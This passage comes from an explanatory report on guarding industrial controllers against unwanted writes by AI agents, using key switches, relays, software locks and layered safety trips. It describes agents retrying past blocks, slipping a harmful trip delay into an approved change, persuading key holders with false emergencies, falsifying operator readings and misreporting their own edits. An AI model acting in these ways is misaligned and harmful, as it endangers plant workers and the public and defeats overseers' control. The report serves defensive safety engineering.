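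Another possibility is a relay that the control room operates over a separate radio link. An agent on the engineering workstation couldn't close the relay as long as the workstation and the radio link shared nothing. The owner would have to pay for and secure a second link, and could no longer be sure that somebody is standing at the cabinet.

Urgent corrections can't wait for the next scheduled visit. If the level sensor at an unmanned tank starts to read five points low at night, an operator can lower the setpoint by the same amount without changing the program. A Logix controller allows this with the switch in RUN. Engineers have to decide in advance which numbers operators may need to change and put limits on them. If changing a setpoint can't fix the fault, the safe course is to stop the tank and send someone in the morning, which means losing a night's production.

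A key is hardest to work with when engineers make frequent online edits, especially while tuning a new process. Three half-hour write windows a week would leave the controller open to changes about 1 per cent of the time, compared with all of the time if someone leaves the switch in REM. This greatly reduces the chance that an outsider who connects at a random moment will find the controller open, but it helps less against an agent that works alongside the engineer and is present for every window. A spare controller lets engineers try several edits and then transfer them together, but the plant has to buy it and keep it matched to the real one.

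Marszal points out that badges, passwords and a separate programming network also protect write access. An agent on the engineering workstation has already bypassed most of these protections.

Remote access also has drawbacks. In the 2026 campaign against US controllers, the FBI and its partners saw attackers target the modems that connect remote equipment and, in one case, install remote-login software on them. An earlier campaign, begun in November 2023, compromised at least 75 controllers made by Unitronics. For sites that depend on cellular modems, the agencies recommend strong authentication, regular reviews of the modems' logs and, if possible, a private network. An owner who uses remote access to avoid driving to the site has to maintain these protections.

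Marszal suggests comparing the risk of travelling to the site with the risk of leaving the controller open to remote changes. This is difficult because companies have records of road accidents and gas leaks, but nobody has measured how much a key reduces the chance of a harmful write. The result should still differ between the two controllers on the tank. The level controller may need an edit every week, but the trip controller's program rarely changes, so its key requires few site visits and protects more.

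### Controllers that have no key

Some controllers are switched between modes by software, such as Siemens' S7-1200 series, which the attackers targeted in 2026. According to the manual for a newer generation, *S7-1200 G2 Programmable Logic Controller* (2025), engineers start and stop the controller with commands from the TIA Portal programming software and can download parts of a project while it is running. RUN on this controller therefore means only that the program is running, whereas on a Logix or Tricon key it also means that the program is protected.

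The programming protection in TIA Portal is only a software permission. The owner can still add a physical barrier by putting a relay in the cable or unplugging the cable, preferably on a link that the operators' screen doesn't use.

CODESYS software lets the control program itself refuse changes. According to CODESYS's *PLC Operation Control via System Variables*, a program can separately block downloads, online edits, forces, value writes and stop commands, if the controller supports the feature. An engineer could use this to add a key to a controller that was built without one:

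1. Wire a key switch to a spare input, so that the input reads 1 only when the key is in the write position.
2. Have the program block downloads and online edits whenever the input reads 0.
3. Leave value writes alone, so that operators can still change the setpoint.

A broken wire would read as 0 and keep the program locked. But this would be a weak position-reading interlock, because the program that does the blocking is also the one the key is meant to protect. One bad download during a write window could delete the check. CODESYS also has one reset command that no program can block, so that owners can't lock themselves out permanently. The command needs extended permissions, which an agent in an administrator's session would have.

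Some controllers have no key but can still require someone to be at the equipment. ABB's *Options (Controller)* describes a login setting that prompts the user to press a button on the controller before the workstation connects. The setting is meant to keep people from logging in to the wrong controller by accident. This is useful with an agent, which could easily confuse two controllers with similar names. It may not stop an agent that sends its own messages to the controller, unless the controller itself enforces the button press.

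Virtual controllers are the hardest case for physical keys. A virtual controller is a program that does the work of a PLC on an ordinary server or industrial computer. *Virtual Control Systems For Real World Applications* (Dietrich, 2026) reports that Audi already builds cars with them. Siemens' *SIMATIC S7-1500V* advertises that an engineer can get the plant running again from anywhere after a fault, whereas a classical controller requires them to go on site. A physical key would also require that trip.

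Safety controllers are also moving into software. Automation World's *Failsafe Virtual PLC* (2025) reports that a version of Siemens's virtual PLC can run safety functions up to SIL 3 without special hardware in the host computer. Pilot customers were using it in March 2025. The SIL 3 rating wouldn't stop an intruder, or an agent with an administrator's password, from replacing the program.

A physical barrier is still possible because virtual controllers still need physical hardware (Wagner, 2026, *Virtualized Control Technology in Practice*). A relay can break one of the server's cables, but the owner has to work out which cables carry writes, and there are more of these than on an ordinary controller. Programs come from TIA Portal, but Siemens delivers the controller itself as an app through a central management system. A relay that cut off only the programming workstation would leave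 that second route open, and someone using it could presumably replace the whole controller along with its program.

The relay also has to cover every server on which the controller might run. Automation World's *Virtual PLCs Explained* (2026) lists automatic restart on another server as a main benefit. If the tank's controller moved to a server with no relay, the key would protect nothing even in its locked position. The owner could fit relays to all the servers or forbid the move. Cutting the management link also prevents the remote repair that Siemens advertises, so an owner who wants strong physical protection gives up much of the reason for buying a virtual controller.

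A key switch wired to the server as an input wouldn't help much. Several virtual controllers may share one server through a hypervisor, the software that divides up the machine. *Taking a Look at the Virtual PLC Technology Stack* warns that an accident or a malicious user at the hypervisor level could affect many controllers at once. Someone with that access could probably also feed a controller a false key position.

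*Improve your systems thanks to virtual PLCs*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, argues that virtual controllers improve physical security. They can sit in a guarded server room instead of in cabinets around the plant, where an intruder could walk up to one. This is true, and it may matter a lot for a remote pumping station. But a locked server room doesn't stop an AI agent, which comes in over the network. If a tank's trip ran on a virtual controller, a float switch wired straight to the upstream valve would be a cheap addition.

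### One engineering network or two

What a key protects also depends on how the safety system connects to the ordinary control system. Emerson distinguishes several arrangements, following a 2016 study by the consultancy ARC Advisory Group:

| Arrangement | What the two systems share | What an agent on the ordinary engineering workstation could reach if someone forgot the safety controller's key |
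|---|---|---|
| Separate | Nothing | Nothing in the safety system |
| Interfaced | Selected data, through a standard protocol | Whatever values the link lets it write |
| Integrated but separate | Engineering tools and operators' screens, but not controllers | Potentially the safety program, if the session has the rights |
| Common | The controllers as well | Potentially both programs |

The usual argument for keeping the systems apart is that an attacker then has to break into both. Emerson, which sells integrated systems but not common ones, replies that isolation is less complete than it looks. Engineers carry files to an isolated system on removable drives and connect laptops that may be out of date. The owner also has to maintain two sets of defences for decades.

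Its best example is that some interfaced safety systems let the ordinary control system switch off a trip for maintenance. On the tank, an agent at the operators' screen could bypass the trip and then raise the setpoint to 105 per cent. The tank would overflow even though the safety controller's key was locked and its program unchanged. DeltaV's safety controller can limit bypasses to one at a time and remove a bypass after a set period. Only the time limit would help here, because the trip has one level sensor and a single bypass would disable it.

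This is a good argument for enforcing bypass limits in the safety controller, but it doesn't show that a shared engineering network is safer. Emerson acknowledges that the same limits work in an interfaced system. An integrated system also relies more on the key, because the same workstation may serve both controllers. An agent asked to tidy up the level program could then reach the trip with the same tools.

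Emerson's partial remedy is for the plant to fit smart-card readers only to certain workstations and allow safety engineers to log in only there. Emerson calls this a best effort because the workstations are otherwise ordinary. It also recommends against remote access to the safety system's engineering stations, even though its lock would make remote changes fairly convenient.

The number of safety functions in each controller also matters, because turning the controller's key unlocks them all. Traditional designs may put hundreds of functions in one controller behind one key. If a controller held 200, an engineer who turned its key to correct a single trip level would expose all 200. DeltaV spreads the functions over many small controllers. With ten in each, the same correction would expose only ten.

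That advantage depends on where the key is. All traffic to a group of DeltaV safety controllers passes through a gateway, and the owner can rely on a key there instead of one on each controller. Once someone turns the gateway's key, software alone determines which controllers to unlock, so an agent with the right account could unlock every controller in the group. Using both sets of keys prevents this, but someone must then turn a second key for each change.

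The gateway also has its own software lock, so sensor settings can be changed while program downloads stay blocked, which a single traditional key doesn't allow. In Emerson's example, a technician who needs to change a sensor's range unlocks the safety controller, which passes the new setting to the sensor, while the gateway stays locked and blocks program downloads.

Emerson's *Smart Approaches to Safety System Implementation* (2026) puts less emphasis on the choice between separate and integrated systems. In both, the sensors, safety controllers and valves are behind the gateway and the engineering workstation is outside it. That boundary is sensible if an agent may be working at the workstation, but the gateway runs on firmware, so it gives less assurance than an unplugged cable.

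### What the standards and agencies ask for

The security standard ISA/IEC 62443-3-2, as Emerson quotes it, requires owners to group safety-critical equipment in zones that are "logically or physically separated" from the rest. Firewall rules can provide logical separation, so the standard lets owners choose an integrated system. IEC 61511's rules on write access don't require a physical key.

The US agencies are stricter about controllers that already have a mode switch. They advise keeping it in the run position and make no exception for distant controllers. But they don't tell owners to buy controllers with keys, and they accept software protection where the switch exists only in software.

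The official advice therefore supports Emerson's view that a plant should use both a physical key and a software lock. It gives less support to operators who leave distant controllers open to remote changes to avoid a trip to the site. An operator may still have good reason to do so in a field full of hydrogen sulfide, but should then record the decision, restrict the modem and keep AI agents off any workstation that can reach those controllers.

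## How the layers combine and what they leave open

A plant with both a software lock and a physical key has two layers of protection against an unwanted write, and usually others behind them. An extra layer helps most if it keeps working when the others fail. Whether it does depends on what the layers share, such as a computer, a supplier or the person who holds the key.

### Defence in depth

Safety engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides the regulator's reviews of digital systems in reactors, describes a plant as successive layers, or "echelons of defense". Unacceptable harm to the public follows only if every layer fails.

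The main threat to this scheme is a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail for the same reason. Identical copies of a program contain the same mistakes, and testing may not reveal them because most digital systems are too complex to test fully. Layers can also share networks, controllers, power supplies or operators' stations, sometimes without anyone noticing. The NRC therefore looks for independence between layers, and for diversity, which means using different designs for the same job.

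The NRC wrote this guidance about hidden design faults in reactors, not intruders or AI agents, but it touches on unauthorised access. Under the guidance, designers who add cybersecurity features should make sure a safety system has no electronic path for such access. NRC staff would accept a hardware one-way device as a means of doing this.

### Five layers on the tank

The tank from the earlier sections could have five layers against an unwanted write by an agent:

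| Layer | What it does | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's training and instructions | Make an unwanted attempt less likely | The agent misreads its task, or someone hides instructions in the text it reads |
| Software permissions | Refuse the write | A wrong setting, a misused login or a software flaw |
| Write interlock | Blocks the write unless someone has opened it | Someone leaves the key out of RUN, or the write takes another route |
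| Safety controller | Shuts the upstream valve at 90 per cent | A hidden fault, or a write to the safety controller itself |
| Mechanical protection | Carries away excess liquid | A blocked pipe, or more flow than the designers allowed for |

On an open tank, the mechanical protection could be an overflow pipe to a walled basin. A closed, pressurised vessel would have a relief valve, which a spring holds shut until the pressure inside pushes it open. Neither contains a program, so no message can change how it works.

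The trip and the overflow pipe protect only against a high level. If an agent's edit kept the inlet valve shut, neither would stop the tank from running dry. A plant therefore has to check its layers separately for each kind of harm.

Training and instructions are probably the least dependable layer. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from Australia's cybersecurity agency (ASD's ACSC) and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that agents may bypass their instructions to reach a goal and may behave differently during tests. A cloud provider may also change the model without notifying the plant. Vyas and colleagues recommend recording the model's version with every decision and replaying a set of recorded plant faults after each update.

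### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose an agent attempts an unwanted program write to the level controller twice a year. The software permissions fail to stop 1 attempt in 50, and the controller's key is out of RUN 3 per cent of the time. These figures are invented, since nobody has published real ones. If the layers fail independently, the expected number of unwanted writes is

2 × 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0012 a year,

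or about one in 830 years.

This multiplication assumes that each attempt happens at a single moment that has nothing to do with the key's position. But an agent that finds the key in RUN at noon can try again at one o'clock. AI models adapted when blocked in a laboratory test by the consultancy Booz Allen, as Townsend reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (2026). If the agent keeps trying until someone turns the key, the key only delays the write. The figure then approaches

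2 × 0.02 = 0.04 a year,

or one in 25 years. That is 33 times as high, because 1 ÷ 0.03 is about 33. The key's whole contribution to the calculation has disappeared.

Most real cases would fall between these two figures, depending on how long the agent persists. Suppose the key is out of RUN once a month for 22 hours, which is 3 per cent of the month's 730 hours. An attempt that lasts a day overlaps this write window if it starts during those 22 hours or in the 24 hours before them, so the chance of an overlap is 46 in 730.

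| How long each attempt lasts | Chance of meeting a write window | Unwanted writes a year |
|---|---|---|
| A moment | 3% | 0.0012 |
| One day | 6% | 0.0025 |
| One week | 26% | 0.010 |
| A month or more | 100% | 0.04 |

Shortening the monthly window from 22 hours to 7 would cut the risk from momentary attempts by about two thirds, but it would not reduce the risk from an agent that persists for a month. Noticing such an agent and stopping it within a day would cut that risk from 0.04 to 0.0025. ASD's ACSC recommends prioritizing reviews of cases in which an agent has triggered a guardrail. A relay in the data line makes these reviews slightly harder, because a blocked write never reaches the controller and leaves no record there. The plant therefore needs a monitor on the workstation's side of the relay.

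Attempts may also cluster in write windows even if the agent never retries, because it may be working alongside the engineer who turns the key. If half of the unwanted attempts fell within windows, the figure would be

0.04 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.03) ≈ 0.02 a year,

or 17 times the first estimate.

Disconnecting the agent before anyone turns the key would break this link. If the agent runs on its own computer, a key switch with a changeover contact could do this without software, because turning the key to connect the programming port would also disconnect the agent's cable. The switch wouldn't stop a script the agent had already left on the engineering workstation.

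Repeated attempts can weaken the software permissions too. If the 1 in 50 is the chance that a setting is wrong, retrying makes no difference, because the setting is either right or wrong. But if it is the chance that a filter misjudges any given request at random, an agent that tried 50 times would have about a 64 per cent chance of getting past it. With enough retries against both layers, the figure would approach the full two writes a year.

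### One workstation for two controllers

The tank's trip should keep most unwanted writes to the level controller from overfilling the tank. If every such write would otherwise overfill it, and the trip fails one time in 1,000 (also invented figures), then with a persistent agent the tank would overfill 0.04 × 0.001 = 0.00004 times a year, or once in 25,000 years.

Now suppose that one workstation serves both controllers, and that in one case out of ten, an agent that gets through to the level controller also finds the safety controller's key out of RUN and disables the trip. The tank would then overfill about 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.004 times a year, or once in 250 years. The risk is 100 times as high, even though the trip's hardware is just as reliable. Buying a better safety controller would hardly change the risk, since almost all of it now comes from the shared workstation.

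Some shared causes are harder to see on a network diagram. An engineer who reviews the agent's program, turns the key and tests the result may carry the same misunderstanding through every step. ASD's ACSC suggests having redundant agents check one another's work, but two agents built on the same model may well miss the same error. The plant's kill switch for the agent may also depend on a network that the agent has disrupted, and Atos' *Securing agentic AI in OT and critical infrastructure*, an article from an IT services company, calls such a switch "a false comfort".

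According to the NRC, traditional design analysis can't predict how likely a shared design fault is, but engineers can still study its effects. NRC reviewers therefore ask what the plant would do if the fault occurred, as they did for the Tricons at Diablo Canyon.

An owner can do the same for an engineering workstation by assuming an agent controls it and crossing out every layer the agent could defeat. If the tank's two controllers share a workstation and both keys are out of RUN, only the overflow pipe is left. If each controller has its own workstation and the two aren't connected, the trip is left as well. This exercise is probably more useful than the multiplication because it doesn't depend on guessed probabilities.

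### Harm through permitted values

A write interlock that blocks only program changes still lets an agent write values. On the level controller, a limit in the program, such as the 70 per cent cap on the setpoint, has to block harmful values.

A permitted range doesn't always protect the equipment. An agent that switched the setpoint between 50 and 70 per cent every minute would stay within the range but could wear out the inlet valve. The program should also limit how often the setpoint can change and by how much.

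Other values are within range but unsuitable for the plant's current condition. Vyas and colleagues give the example of a temperature target that a process can't reach because its cooling is already at full power. For changes that take effect slowly, they suggest comparing predicted readings with actual ones as they come in. If the tank's setpoint moved from 60 to 65 per cent and the level hadn't risen after ten minutes, the controller could restore the old setpoint and alert an operator.

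Attackers are already interested in value writes. NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint advisory with four other US agencies, describes intruders who use AI to generate scripts that look like monitoring tools. The scripts read and write data blocks, the memory areas where these controllers store values. The agencies think the intruders are mostly exploring and preparing for later attacks.

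The NSA advises owners to set up alerts for unauthorised writes to data blocks. An alert helps people respond, but only after the value has changed. A limit in the program can reject the value immediately. For a number as important as the trip level, storing it as a constant is safer still, because the key protects it.

### A harmful program in an approved window

Suppose the plant asks the agent to lower the trip level from 90 to 88 per cent because of the larger pump. The agent does so but also adds a 30-second delay before the trip acts, describing it as a way to avoid false trips. An engineer approves the program, turns the key and downloads it.

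At full flow, the larger pump can raise the level from 88 per cent to the rim in 24 seconds, so the tank would overflow before the safety controller signalled the valve to shut. Every layer meant to block unauthorised writes would have worked, because an authorised person made the change.

The plant's test might not reveal a delay in the controller's response. If the engineer feeds the safety controller a signal of 88 per cent and checks a minute later, the controller will already have ordered the valve to shut, and the engineer won't know whether it did so in time. The test therefore needs a time limit as well as a trip level.

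Comparing the loaded program's checksum with the approved version's wouldn't help either, because the approved version already contained the delay. The comparison catches only a file that someone swapped or altered after the review.

To catch the delay, the plant needs an independent review before approval. Someone who didn't work on the change with the agent should compare the old and new programs line by line and check the differences against the written request, not the agent's summary. A request to change one number should produce one changed number, so an added timer would stand out. CODESYS warns that AI-generated changes are often too complex for people to review, which is a good reason to accept only small changes to a safety program.

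ASD's ACSC gives a similar example from office IT. An insider asks an agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall's logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. The harmful request comes with a legitimate task, as the delay does in the tank example.

In the NSA's advisory, the agencies tell owners to investigate writes outside change windows and configuration changes that have no work order. They also tell owners to check for changes in ladder logic, a graphical language for controller programs, and to compare the firmware version with a trusted backup. These checks would catch many intrusions, but the delay arrived during an approved window and under a valid work order.

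CISA and its partners advise running an AI system's recommendations through the plant's existing change management process. They also recommend testing AI systems on non-production equipment first, with real hardware in the later stages. If the plant treated the agent's program the same way, a test with a simulated tank that filled at the pump's full speed would expose the delay.

### Persuading the person with the key

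An agent can't turn the key itself, but it may be able to persuade a technician to. It might report that the trip's program has a fault that will shut the tank down overnight, and that a corrected version is ready to load. The technician then fetches the key and starts a write window. The agent may mean no harm and have simply misread the data. If such requests usually succeed, the 3 per cent in the calculation means little, because the agent can get the key moved out of RUN by asking.

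When a technician with a key acts for an agent that has none, the situation resembles what security specialists call a confused deputy. In the version that ASD's ACSC describes, the roles are reversed, and a person with few rights gets a trusted agent to use its wider rights for them.

The usual control is to require a second person, but that person needs a separate source of information. If both people read the same summary from the agent, the second signature adds little. One could read the level sensor's display while the other phones the control room to ask whether anyone has noticed a fault. The request for the key should also cite an approved change in a record that the agent can't edit.

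A plant could go further and refuse all urgent changes to its safety programs. If someone suspects that the trip is faulty, the operators shut the upstream valve and leave the program alone until the engineers have reviewed it. The plant loses some production, but a convincing story about an emergency then leads the operators to make the tank safe instead of opening a write window.

ASD's ACSC says that the people who design or operate a system, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. This rule is easy to apply to a key, because a person has to turn it every time. But people may still approve requests too readily. A technician who has agreed to 30 sensible requests from an agent may not look closely at the next one.

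There seems to be no public case of an agent persuading a plant's key holder to open an interlock, so nobody knows how often such persuasion would work. ASD's ACSC notes that some AI systems have given false information or hidden what they could do, but at a plant, an agent's honest mistake seems at least as likely as deception.

### Misleading the operators

An agent can also influence the plant through what it tells the operators, without writing to a controller. The controller's key doesn't protect the software on the operators' screens. If an agent edited that software to multiply every level reading by 0.7, the screen would show 56 per cent when the real level reached 80 per cent and the alarm sounded. An operator might reasonably decide the alarm was faulty and silence it.

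The tank already has two level sensors, one for each controller. A simple circuit or a separate display could compare them and raise an alarm if they differed by more than five percentage points. The alarm would reveal a faulty sensor, but operators could spot a false number on the screen only if they could also see the true readings. A gauge on the tank, or a display wired straight to the trip's sensor, would let them check the screen against a reading the agent couldn't change.

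CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check an AI system's output against other sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. They also warn that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand. False alarms from an AI system can also distract operators when they need to concentrate.

An agent's account of its own work needs the same kind of check. In Joo and Kim's experiment, agents reported setpoint changes they had never made. ASD's ACSC recommends comparing agents' reports with system logs, using several independent monitors, and denying agents write access to the logs.

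### What the agencies advise

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners wrote that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants because the models can produce plausible but false information. The agencies also advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, since problems can grow before operators notice them.

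The guidance is less specific about program changes. Where AI updates control logic, the guidance suggests using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or "state changes" to create points at which a person can step in. A key switch that someone has to move before the controller accepts a new program would fit this description, but so would a confirmation button on a screen. None of the guidance's four principles mentions a key switch or recommends physically blocking program writes.

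Two of its other recommendations would help with agents on engineering workstations. An AI system should have its own identity in the logs, so that investigators can tell its actions from the engineer's. Owners should be able to disable AI features in equipment they buy and return each process to ordinary automation or manual control. The tank would easily meet this last requirement if the agent only gave advice, since the level controller would keep running without the agent.

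The May 2026 guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners is stricter about what agents may do. It advises organisations to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to prevent them from taking high-impact actions without prior human approval. Changing the program of a running controller is not low-risk, so an owner following this advice literally wouldn't give an agent live write access at all. But the agencies wrote the document mainly for office IT and refer readers to the December 2025 guidance on governing AI in plants. Most of the controls it recommends are in software.

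Later official publications deal more with incidents and attackers. In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the NSA listed ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue AI agents, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, according to Townsend's *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (2026). A plant's incident plan could specify who may disconnect an agent and who then checks the controllers' programs.

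CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) reports numerous US incidents, some at critical infrastructure organisations, in which attackers used AI agents to automate parts of an intrusion. CISA found that the agents made attacks faster and more widespread but didn't change the attackers' basic techniques, and it therefore calls defence in depth "even more important".

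The official advice to keep a controller's mode switch in the run position comes from the 2026 advisory on attacks against US controllers. Neither the December 2025 nor the May 2026 guidance on AI applies that advice to agents that a plant's own staff have installed.
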